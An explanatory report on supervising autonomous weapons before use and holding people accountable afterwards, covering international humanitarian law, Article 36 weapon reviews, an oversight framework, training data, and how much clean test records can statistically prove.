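# Human oversight of autonomous weapons: supervision before use and legal accountability after it

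## Autonomous weapons and the two kinds of human oversight

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. An early example is the naval contact mine, which explodes when a ship touches it and which states agreed to limit in 1907. Newer autonomous weapons combine radar, cameras and software, and some search a wide area before they strike. In every case, nobody chooses the individual target, so if a human is to remain responsible for the result, that responsibility must be secured at some other point.

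Humans can oversee autonomous weapons through supervision before use and legal accountability after it, which lawyers call *ex ante* and *ex post* oversight. Supervision involves checking a weapon's design, training data, testing, legality and deployment before it attacks. After an attack, investigators and courts examine the harm and hold a person, a company or a state legally responsible. Armed forces already apply both kinds of oversight to ordinary weapons, but autonomy makes both harder.

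### What happens after activation

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, explains how autonomous weapons work in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight or a radio signal. The weapon compares the measurement with a target profile, a generalized pattern that represents the kind of thing its user wants to hit, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon "selects" a target only in the sense that a match triggers the strike.

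*Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, describes the profile as technically necessary for any system that finds and strikes targets independently, and as the means by which operators understand what the system can do. But a profile describes a class of objects, so the user does not know which member will trigger a strike, or when or where. How much this matters depends on the class. The ICRC observes that a weapon that reacts to the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, whereas one that looks for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers may well hit a similar truck full of fleeing civilians.

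A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to count as autonomous. The US Department of Defense also defines autonomous weapons by the role of the human operator, not by technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains. The department's directive defines that operator as a person, as Aurel Sari, a legal scholar at the University of Exeter, notes in a working paper (2026).

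Close-in weapon systems on warships are a standard example of autonomous weapons. Radar detects an incoming missile, a computer matches its speed and course to the profile of a threat, and a gun opens fire, often before a sailor could have aimed it. Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles in much the same way. Some loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and dive onto a target, react to enemy radar. Mines are also crude autonomous weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes an American design in which people would do part of the targeting. The ATACMS missile was to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of vehicles that a human operator had picked. Each submunition would then find and attack its own armoured target.

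Most autonomous weapons now in service operate within narrow limits. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, with an operator supervising almost all of them in real time and able to intervene. Mines are the main exception, and states wrote separate treaties on them because of the harm they do to civilians. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2022), a survey of ten systems for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, points to these limits loosening, with a widening scope of operation, more types of target and more systems that operate together.

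A weapon is not autonomous in this sense just because it can navigate by itself or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. The definition also excludes decision-support software, which recommends targets to people who then decide whether to attack. This distinction is harder to apply in practice. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes, argues that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts, without understanding why, has no meaningful control. The weapon would still not count as autonomous, even though the person's decision might be little more than a formality.

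On 4 September 2026, a group of governmental experts agreed by consensus on a description of *lethal* autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states negotiate on the subject. Its description covers weapons and technological components "operating together" if, with no human operator stepping in, they can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari doubts that this wording settles much. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which would exclude, for example, a weather station if a missile battery can operate without its data. Under the new text, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it *could* feed a targeting network, and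 the parts that make up the weapon might change from one strike to the next. The group's chair maintains that the meaning has not changed. If Sari is right, the people who must review a weapon before use may not know in advance which parts it includes. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the CCW conference of November 2026 agreed only to more talks and left open whether any future rules will be binding.

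### Three rules for the people who attack

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules on attacks matter most for autonomous weapons.

*Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the test by its nature. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers meets it only while it is used that way. People's status can also change. A civilian loses protection from attack while taking a direct part in hostilities, and a soldier gains it by surrendering or being disabled by a wound.

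*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker could expect when deciding to attack, so an attack is not unlawful merely because it turns out badly.

*Precautions* are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and they must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must call off or pause an attack once they can see they have the wrong target or the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit.

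These duties fall on people. The treaty text on precautions refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Roff and Moyes infer from it that the drafters expected human beings to exercise judgement about each attack. A machine can perform technical tasks along the way, but it cannot take over the duty to decide whether an attack is lawful, and only the people who use it can break the law.

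With an autonomous weapon, the legal judgement has to be made earlier. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, because that is the last moment at which a person can assess whether it is lawful. The commander must therefore be satisfied at activation that every strike that might follow would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. Views differ on when an attack begins and how much it can include. Roff and Moyes warn that the more broadly armed forces define "attack", the less a commander will know about the places and people an attack includes. A single judgement could then cover strikes that the commander could not realistically have foreseen.

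### From design to investigation

Several groups of people handle a weapon before anyone activates it, and others may examine it afterwards. The table sets out the usual order.

| Step | Who acts | What they do | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Defence officials and the manufacturer's engineers | Decide what the weapon is for, what its sensors and target profile will be, and how a person can stop it | Before use |
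| Training | Developers and military instructors | Choose the data for any software that learns; teach operators the weapon's limits | Before use |
| Testing | Company and military test engineers | Measure how the weapon performs in realistic conditions | Before use |
| Legal review | Government lawyers with technical advisers | Assess whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances | Before use |
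| Approval | Senior officials and officers | Allow forces to field it, perhaps with conditions | Before use |
| Activation | Commander and operator | The commander decides to use it and sets the limits of the mission; the operator switches it on | Before use |
| Strike | Operator, if the weapon permits monitoring | Watches the weapon and stops it if necessary | Between the two |
| Investigation | Military investigators, prosecutors and courts | Establish what happened and who must answer for it | After use |

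The official US directive, which CNAS (2023) published with annotations, covers a similar sequence of stages, from design through development, acquisition, testing and fielding to employment. In practice, these stages overlap and repeat. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires legal review during a weapon's study or development as well as at its adoption, and a later change to the software may call for another review.

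Each group also relies on the work of others. A commander trusts test results, and the test engineers trusted someone's assumption about where forces would use the weapon. After a bad strike, an investigator has to work back through these results and assumptions. Roff and Moyes place primary accountability on those whose actions most directly tie the system together, usually the commander or the operator in a mission, but they insist that accountability must also extend to the organizations that produced the weapon.

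Supervision during a mission has features of both kinds of oversight. An operator watching a loitering munition after activation can still prevent harm from the next strike, as a tester or reviewer can before use. Investigators can later examine the same operator's conduct, including what the screen showed, how many seconds there were to react, and why nobody pressed the stop button. People who expect to answer for a strike also have a reason to take more care over the design, review and activation, which is why Roff and Moyes treat accountability as part of human control.

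### The Verdiesen framework

A timeline shows when people act, but not whether the machine, its operators and the institutions above them can each do their part. Ilse Verdiesen developed a framework to address this with Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum, who supervised the resulting doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) prefers "oversight" to "control" because, to engineers and soldiers, control usually implies the power to cause or prevent an outcome directly, and nobody has that power over an autonomous weapon already on its way. Oversight also includes the institutions that set limits and demand explanations.

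The framework is a grid of three phases (before, during and after deployment) and three layers. The technical layer covers the weapon's inputs, feedback and output. The socio-technical layer concerns the people who work with the weapon, including whether they understand it well enough to supervise it and explain what it did. The governance layer consists of political and military institutions. Verdiesen fills the nine cells with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use for existing weapons.

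| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | UN or NATO mission mandate | Targeting process, the military's planning cycle for attacks | Review of the mission for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement and area of responsibility | Forward air controller, who governs the release of weapons | After-action report, which reaches prosecutors through the military police |
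| Technical | Weapon control status, which sets the level of control over a weapon | Feedback that guides some missiles in flight | Assessment of the damage, including collateral damage |

With an autonomous weapon, gaps in oversight appear during the mission. People set the weapon's goal, but the weapon runs its own feedback loop, and people do not direct the particular actions it takes to pursue that goal. This leaves a gap in the socio-technical layer. Verdiesen finds another in the governance layer, because the armed forces run the targeting process themselves and no independent institution monitors the weapon during the mission. Both gaps also weaken oversight after the mission. If nobody outside the unit can confirm what happened, the after-action report is hard to check, and any later review will share its weaknesses.

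The framework's most useful point is that later oversight depends on earlier information. The socio-technical gap is plain for a weapon that nobody can recall, but most systems now in service have a supervisor, and Verdiesen leaves open how far that supervisor could intervene effectively. The other gap, the lack of an independent monitor, also exists for ordinary weapons under the Dutch arrangements. Autonomy removes the soldier who chose the target and could later explain the choice. Verdiesen improved the framework with comments from academic, military and industry experts and acknowledges that it still needs structured validation. The framework helps identify missing checks but does not measure how much harm their absence causes.

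People may learn nothing from even a complete set of oversight instruments. Verdiesen notes that the findings of Dutch mission reviews are often not reflected in the next mandate, perhaps because the UN or NATO writes the mandates while the Netherlands conducts the reviews.

### Responsibility, liability and accountability

Moral responsibility can be a duty to make sure that something does or does not happen, and supervision before use gives people such duties. After harm, it is normally fair to blame someone only if they were capable of acting responsibly, helped cause the outcome and did something wrong without a good excuse.

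Legal liability is the consequence the law attaches to an event, such as punishment or a duty to pay compensation. It often follows blame, but it doesn't have to. Most serious crimes require proof of *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness, but a state can owe reparation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is convicted.

Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to a body that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. An officer who fully explains their conduct to a military court has been accountable, even if the court finds no fault.

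Suppose an autonomous drone, activated to attack military trucks, destroys a truck with a family inside. In one version, the commander knew refugees were using the road and sent the drone anyway, and the army never opened an inquiry. This is an accountability gap, because someone is clearly to blame but no legal process makes anyone answer for the deaths. In another version, everyone took proper care, and the drone failed through a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. A legal process still makes the state answer for the deaths, through a published inquiry and compensation for the relatives. Some philosophers would see a responsibility gap here, because a machine has killed people and no human can fairly be blamed, while others deny that such cases arise.

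The two gaps need different remedies, though writers on autonomous weapons often treat them as one. Independent investigators with access to the drone's records could close the gap in the first version. In the second, they could find out what went wrong, but there might be no culprit to identify.

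## Legal review before a weapon is adopted

States use legal review to check whether a weapon can be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers new "means" of warfare (equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack) and new "methods" (the ways a force uses its weapons). Reviewers must apply every rule of international law that binds the state, so human rights and environmental law can matter alongside the law of armed conflict.

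The treaty leaves the procedure to each state. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the ICRC, Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006) treat a formal standing procedure as the legal minimum. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reads the duty more loosely, so that a temporary committee or a single official can carry out a review if they have the legal expertise and can understand the technical evidence.

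### When the duty applies, and to whom

Study begins when a state examines a possible weapon, for example by paying a university or company to research it. Buchan thinks a fairly light review is enough at this stage and that development calls for a more intensive one. Acquisition means buying or otherwise obtaining the weapon from someone else. Adoption means putting it into service, and the review at this last stage can be shorter if the state has already cleared the weapon.

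Starting the review early can save money, because procurement can take years and a state that puts off the legal questions may pay for a weapon it can never use. Lawand and colleagues also insist that a buyer must carry out its own review, whatever the manufacturer or another government has concluded. Practice is somewhat less strict. In reply to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the Dutch authorities said that they never rely on a manufacturer's legal assurances but may accept those of a foreign government that can substantiate them or has earned their trust. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) contains this reply and those of eight other states.

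More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel are not, but both review their new weapons. The US review policy dates from 1974, three years before the Protocol, and aims to keep American weapons consistent with domestic law and the international rules that bind the country. Because the review is only a policy and the United States is not party to the Protocol, a future administration could weaken it without breaching Article 36.

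Experts and governments disagree about whether states outside Additional Protocol I have a legal duty to review weapons. Lawand and colleagues argue that they do, because a state can hardly comply with the ban on illegal weapons without checking what it buys. The US government expressly denies that Article 36 of the Protocol reflects customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do in the belief that they are legally bound to do it. Buchan sees poor compliance by the Protocol's own parties as a further obstacle to a customary rule, but derives a narrower duty from the general obligation to "respect and ensure respect" for international humanitarian law. This duty would require a state to review a weapon before fielding it, but not while studying or developing it, and the review would cover only compliance with humanitarian law.

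### From the evidence to the decision

A review normally begins when the officials who run a weapons programme notify the reviewers or ask for an opinion. They supply a technical description, the intended targets and the way in which forces will use the weapon. Lawand and colleagues advise reviewers to examine the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including failure rates, as well as the area the weapon covers and whether its users can limit its effects in time and space. Doctors may need to assess the wounds it causes, and scientists its effects on the environment. Reviewers should also have the power to order more tests. (How engineers run those tests, and what the results can prove, is a matter for the next section.)

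The reviewers then have to decide what the weapon's "normal or expected" use will be. They need not consider every possible misuse, since soldiers could misuse almost any weapon. This limit is sensible, but it can leave some later uses unreviewed. If an army expects to send a loitering munition against radars in an empty desert, the reviewers will assess that use, and their approval will be of little help to a commander who later wants to send it over a city.

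Reviewers usually start with specific prohibitions. Treaties and customary law ban poison, chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind, among others, and parties to the 1997 mine ban treaty may not use anti-personnel mines. If no specific ban applies, reviewers turn to general rules. A weapon is unlawful if it is of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, which means harm to combatants that serves no military purpose. It is also unlawful if it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. US reviewers ask much the same questions. States party to the Protocol must also consider whether the weapon can be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

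Lawyers disagree about how a review should use the Martens clause. The clause, which first appeared in a treaty of 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. Lawand and colleagues say reviewers should test a weapon directly against these principles if no other rule applies. Buchan replies that state practice supports using the clause only to interpret other rules. The answer could decide whether a weapon that selects human targets passes review, since many objections to such weapons are based on conscience more than on any particular treaty.

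The reviewers can approve the weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it. Conditions are common; the Dutch reviewers told SIPRI that they had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without them. A condition can limit where forces use the weapon and what they attack with it, or require a change in its design. For an autonomous incendiary weapon, for instance, Buchan would have the reviewer allow attacks only on structures or vehicles with nobody in or near them. The German government asks whether there is a "sufficiently broad range" of realistic operations in which its forces could use the weapon lawfully, a more demanding test than finding a single lawful use.

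### Predicting what a soldier used to judge

When reviewing an ordinary weapon, lawyers can leave most questions of targeting law until the weapon is used. Whether a rifle shot respects the rule of distinction depends on the soldier who fires it, which a ministry lawyer cannot assess in advance. The US authorities told Boulanin and Verbruggen that targeting issues do not generally determine whether a weapon is lawful, because they may depend on the facts of a particular operation. US lawyers therefore review the weapon first and later review each operation that employs it, according to a government statement quoted in *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

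Autonomy makes the division of labour between reviewers and commanders hard to maintain, because developers settle much of the weapon's behaviour long before the operation. The commander must still decide whether an attack would be lawful, but cannot do so without knowing how the weapon is likely to behave. Reviewers therefore have to consider part of the law of targeting. They cannot judge the proportionality of a strike not yet planned, but they can assess whether the weapon is predictable enough for a commander to judge it. The ICRC concludes that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable to its reviewer. It adds that a weapon so opaque that its user cannot control its effects may be indiscriminate by nature and therefore already prohibited under existing law.

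Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. Suppose that in tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer need not reject it, and can instead give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle can comply with the rule of distinction. The value of such a review depends on whether this guidance reaches commanders. Experts who met in Sydney in 2023 stressed that users and their legal advisers need to know the operational conditions for which reviewers cleared a weapon.

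The example assumes that the tests reveal where the vehicle fails. Tests of software that relies on machine learning may not do so. Its developers cannot always explain why it works, so a good record in trials might be partly luck. They may also have trained it on incomplete or biased data, which may make it behave unexpectedly in new surroundings. An enemy can also deceive it, for instance by altering the appearance of a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. According to Buchan, the technical experts must satisfy the reviewer on these points. If they cannot, the reviewer could limit the weapon to defensive tasks or stable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If such restrictions are inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

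Dutch reviewers told SIPRI in 2017 that they did not usually consider a weapon's reliability, since procurement officials already checked it to protect their own personnel, but that they could consider it if they had the data. The procurement check makes sense for a shell that might explode in the barrel, but an unreliable target profile in an autonomous weapon endangers civilians, and a test designed to protect the crew could miss it.

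States must also decide what to review. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. The Netherlands and Switzerland likewise include a targeting sensor when they review the missile system it serves. Software that only recommends targets is not a weapon, but Buchan would still review it as a means of warfare if it feeds into targeting. On this basis, Lavender, an Israeli system that marks suspected members of armed groups for human analysts to check, would need a review. The US requirement covers weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare, so similar software could go unreviewed there unless it forms part of a weapon. Sari's doubts about the new CCW description are quite relevant here, because it may leave the boundaries of a networked weapon unclear.

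### Software updates and continued learning

A state must review an approved weapon again if it modifies the weapon in a way that alters its function. It should also repeat the review if it joins a treaty that affects the weapon's legality, and Lawand and colleagues recommend a new review when new evidence emerges about how the weapon performs. An armed force can now change a weapon's behaviour through software alone, so whether the weapon is reviewed again can depend on whether a software update counts as a modification.

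Under the test Buchan proposes, a weapon needs a new review if it is materially changed. A lighter airframe that saves fuel would not require one, but altering a program that defended a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into their networks would. The ICRC similarly calls for a new review of an autonomous weapon whenever a change, including one that the software makes by learning, alters how the weapon selects or attacks targets. An update that added a new type of vehicle to the target profile would presumably need a review under either test.

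Other specialists want reviewers to stay involved from design through service. In a 2024 article for the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, Damian Copeland divides the review of an autonomous weapon into three stages. Reviewers first inform the designers of the state's legal obligations. Before the weapon is used in armed conflict, they determine whether it is lawful, and they then monitor whether it remains lawful in service. Australia's defence department has adopted a similar approach in its guidance and plans to extend reviews across the weapon's whole life. Buchan, however, rejects the idea that Article 36 requires continuous review.

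The disagreement may matter less in practice than in law. Under Buchan's test, somebody still has to notice that a material change has occurred. The officials responsible for an ordinary update can submit it to the reviewers. But when a weapon keeps learning in the field, its behaviour may drift without any official deciding to modify it, and without monitoring nobody would know to ask for a review.

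Countries differ on who can start or reopen a review. The head of the Belgian defence ministry's legal department can reopen a case, and Norway's committee can begin an assessment on its own initiative. In Sweden, a request from the agency concerned triggers the review, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. Dutch reviewers can reopen an opinion, and they can also approve a weapon on the condition that it comes back for review after a set period. A fixed date would suit learning software fairly well, because the review would take place even if nobody noticed that the software had changed. The weapon would still go unchecked between reviews, so a cautious reviewer might prefer to prohibit learning after activation.

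### How many states review, and how independently

Researchers know of fewer than 20 states that conduct reviews. Vincent Boulanin gave this figure in comments published by SIPRI, and The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) repeated it, naming Australia and New Zealand as the only Asia-Pacific states on record as reviewing weapons. The count is old, although Buchan still relied on the 2019 article in 2026. It may also be too low, because a state can review weapons without saying so, but secrecy alone does not convincingly explain the gap between some 20 known reviewers and more than 170 parties. International cooperation on autonomous weapons is also limited. The expert meeting that Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024) summarize in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* drew participants from eight states.

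The states that conduct legal reviews arrange them very differently. The table gives a selection from the replies that Boulanin and Verbruggen collected in 2017, and some details may have changed since.

| State | Who reviews | Effect of the finding | Access to the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Committee of six permanent members from the defence ministry | Advice to the Chief of Defence, usually followed | Officials with a need to know |
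| Germany | Steering group under the defence ministry's legal directorate | Binding unless overruled | Case-by-case decision |
| Netherlands | Committee under the Chief of Defence | Binding once the minister has approved it | Government employees with a need to know |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | Binding, with no appeal | Internal access; the public can request official information |
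| Sweden | Independent delegation that the government appoints | Advice, open to appeal by the requesting agency | Unclassified documents available on request |
| United States | Authorized lawyers in the Department of Defense | Legal opinion; the lawyer alone cannot impose conditions | Generally the office that produced them, though lawyers often share reviews |

Most reviewers work for the institution that wants the weapon. In Britain they are serving military lawyers, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), although a second lawyer checks their written advice. Sweden has gone furthest towards independence, but its delegation relies on documents and test results from the agency that submits the weapon, and its arms technology experts come from defence agencies. Complete separation would have drawbacks, because insiders can see secret performance data and a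 defence ministry that runs the review can write any conditions directly into the operating instructions.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict any of these reviewers are. The Protocol obliges its parties to share their procedures with one another but not their findings, and even the ICRC (2016) asks only for the process to be shared, "not necessarily the outcomes". National practice can also become less open. Lawand and colleagues reported in 2006 that most US reviews were unclassified and publicly available on request, but the US reply to SIPRI in 2017 described the records as classified. A count of rejections would not settle the matter either, because a successful objection may never appear as a rejection. Dutch reviewers, for example, warn the requesting service early if a decision is likely to be negative, so that it can withdraw the weapon or submit another.

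This secrecy can also hide evidence after a bad strike. If the reviewers approved a weapon only for use away from civilians and a commander sent it into a town, that condition is important evidence, but relatives of the dead, and perhaps the court, may have no way to learn that it existed. A later section covers whether the reviewers themselves could be liable.

### Whether reviews are enough

Several governments have presented legal reviews as a basis for dealing with autonomous weapons, as Minor (2016) noted in *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper for the campaign group Article 36. Israel told the CCW's expert meeting in 2016 that reviews were "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare. There is a reasonable case for this view, since the existing rules apply whatever technology a weapon uses, and a reviewer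 can fit conditions to a particular system and its test results, whereas a treaty has to regulate whole categories of weapon. States can also improve their reviews without waiting for a consensus in Geneva. In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a set of good practices for reviews.

The ICRC accepts much of this argument. It considers reviews necessary and expects rigorous ones to produce many of the limits it recommends, but it does not consider them sufficient. States disagree about which limits on autonomous weapons follow from existing law, so two conscientious reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same system. Article 36 also calls for a legal assessment, not an ethical one. In a working paper for the CCW experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) therefore asked for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or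 used to target people and limits the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature.

A reviewer applying the existing rules might approve an autonomous gun to guard a fenced military zone, on condition that the army keeps civilians out and an operator can stop the gun when an enemy soldier tries to surrender. Under the ICRC's proposal, the gun would be unlawful no matter how well the fence kept civilians out. Better reviews cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about which rule reviewers should apply.

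The claim that rigorous reviews are enough has a more practical weakness, because other states have to trust that the reviews are rigorous. France has recommended that governments exchange information on their review procedures and agree on best practice. Governments could go further by publishing the conditions that reviewers set for the use of each autonomous weapon, with sensitive performance data removed. Outsiders could then compare those conditions with how armed forces use the weapon.

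## Testing and approval before a weapon is fielded

Legal reviewers and the senior officials who decide whether forces may field a weapon rely on test evidence from engineers. Tests are good for finding common faults before a weapon hurts anyone, but much worse for showing that a dangerous fault is rare.

### Training data

Engineers can write a simple target profile by hand, such as the frequency and pulse pattern of an enemy radar, and a reviewer can read it. Software that learns has no such written profile. Developers give it many labelled examples, perhaps thermal images of tanks, lorries and buses, and an automatic procedure adjusts it until its outputs match the labels. The examples determine much of what the weapon will later attack, so supervision has to start with them.

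Developers must choose which vehicles, seasons, camera angles and kinds of damage to include in the training images. They also need examples of objects that the weapon must leave alone, which are easy to neglect. Software trained on thousands of images of tanks and hardly any of tractors or ambulances has little chance to learn the difference. The labels need checking as well. If analysts mistake a tractor for a rocket launcher in the training images, the software will learn the mistake, and if the same analysts label the test images, the test will count the mistake as correct.

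Developers hold back some of their data to test the finished software, but they can accidentally fail to keep it separate from the training data. Neighbouring frames of a drone video look almost the same, so if developers split them at random between the training and test sets, the test set will contain near-copies of training images and the score will be too high. Developers can avoid this by keeping each video, or better still all the footage from each location, in a single set.

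A useful record of the training data gives the place, time and sensor used to collect each part, who labelled it and what is missing. Without such a record, a legal reviewer cannot tell whether the data included snow, and an investigator would struggle to trace a bad strike to a gap in the data. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. It also commits the department to minimizing unintended bias in AI, but does not specify what a data set must contain or what form the records should take.

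A system trained on good data can still fail if it later works from outdated information. During the US war with Iran in 2026, a missile strike on a school near a military base killed 175 people, most of them young girls. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, blames outdated information in the Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps to identify targets. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but no longer was by 2016. Maven supports human decisions and is not an autonomous weapon. But an autonomous weapon with a stored list of target locations could fail in the same way, and a test of its image recognition would not reveal the problem.

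### From thresholds to live trials

Before testing begins, someone must decide what counts as a pass. Recognition software usually gives each object a score, and developers choose the score above which the weapon attacks. With a higher threshold, the weapon attacks fewer civilian objects but also misses more real targets.

A single accuracy figure does not show this trade-off. Suppose a weapon searches an area with 20 tanks and 980 civilian vehicles and classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would attack 19 tanks and 49 civilian vehicles. A sensible requirement therefore sets separate limits for missed targets and wrongful attacks, and states how much civilian traffic the testers assumed.

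The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive contains no number, which is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from ship defences to armed drones, but two programmes with very different failure rates could therefore both comply.

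Simulation is the cheapest way to begin testing. Engineers can run the software through millions of computer-generated scenes, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a crowd running across the path of an attack. However, a simulated image may lack the dust, glare or engine heat that confuses a real sensor. Engineers check for this by staging some of the scenes in reality and comparing the results.

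In live trials, testers can fly the weapon's sensor on an ordinary aircraft, without a warhead, and record what it would have attacked. One flight may yield hundreds of encounters with vehicles. Complete weapons are expensive and usually destroy themselves, so testers fire far fewer of them. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still changing the design. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as testers can make them.

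Adversarial testing adds people who try to make the weapon fail. They may build decoys, repaint vehicles, jam the weapon's radio link or feed it false position signals. The US directive calls for confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testing against passive targets would not be enough.

Test reports should also record the conditions of each test, including altitude, weather, background traffic and software version. Buchan proposes a checklist to show commanders where a weapon can comply with the law, but it can be no more reliable than these records.

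### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon has a fixed probability *p* of failing in each trial. If the trials are independent of one another and represent the conditions of real use, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

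(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table shows how likely a weapon that fails once in 1,000 uses is to get through testing without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
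|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 97% |
| 300 | About 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | Practically zero |

If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can conclude only that its failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. These figures are upper bounds, not estimates of the failure rate. A perfect weapon would also complete 300 trials without a failure, and the test cannot distinguish it from one that fails once in 1,000 uses.

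A single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/*n*, so testers would need about 474 trials rather than 300 to support the same 1% claim. Programme staff under pressure may be tempted to fix the fault, start again and report only the series that passed. If the fix did nothing and the weapon's true failure rate was 1%, each new series of 300 trials would have about a 5% chance of producing no failures. Over ten series, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%. Reviewers therefore need the full test history as well as the final result.

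What the testers count as a trial also matters. If only 20 of the 300 trials included a civilian vehicle, the clean record supports an upper bound of about 14% on the rate of wrongful attacks when such vehicles are present. A weapon that searches for targets may also examine thousands of objects in one mission. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly matching each civilian vehicle, and the errors are independent, it has a 39% chance of at least one wrongful match in a mission where it passes 5,000 such vehicles.

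Engineers can fairly object that this calculation ignores other evidence about how the weapon will behave. They may know the physics of a fuse well enough to predict its behaviour, or have years of data on an earlier model. They can also measure how close the software came to a wrong decision, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. Such evidence can justify fewer trials, but it is more convincing for a fuse than for learned image recognition, because nobody has an equally good theory of when the software will mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

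### Why real use differs from the trials

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a test team flies ten missions a day for 30 days, all over the same range. Missions on the same day share the weather, the light and probably the target vehicles, so their results will tend to agree. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number in each group (here, a day) and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a group agree. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 missions are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to between 5% and 6%. If no mission fails, the team cannot estimate *ρ* from the results, because there are no failures to show whether they cluster on particular days.

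A failure rate measured in one mix of terrain may not hold in another. For example, a weapon might fail in 0.1% of attacks in open country and 5% of attacks in towns. If testers run 285 trials in open country and 15 in towns, they have about a 35% chance of seeing no failures and concluding that the overall rate is below 1%. If the army then carries out half its attacks in towns, the real rate will be about 2.5%. More trials in open country would not help much. The testers need enough trials in each type of surroundings to support a separate bound on the failure rate there, or the approval should exclude the surroundings they did not test.

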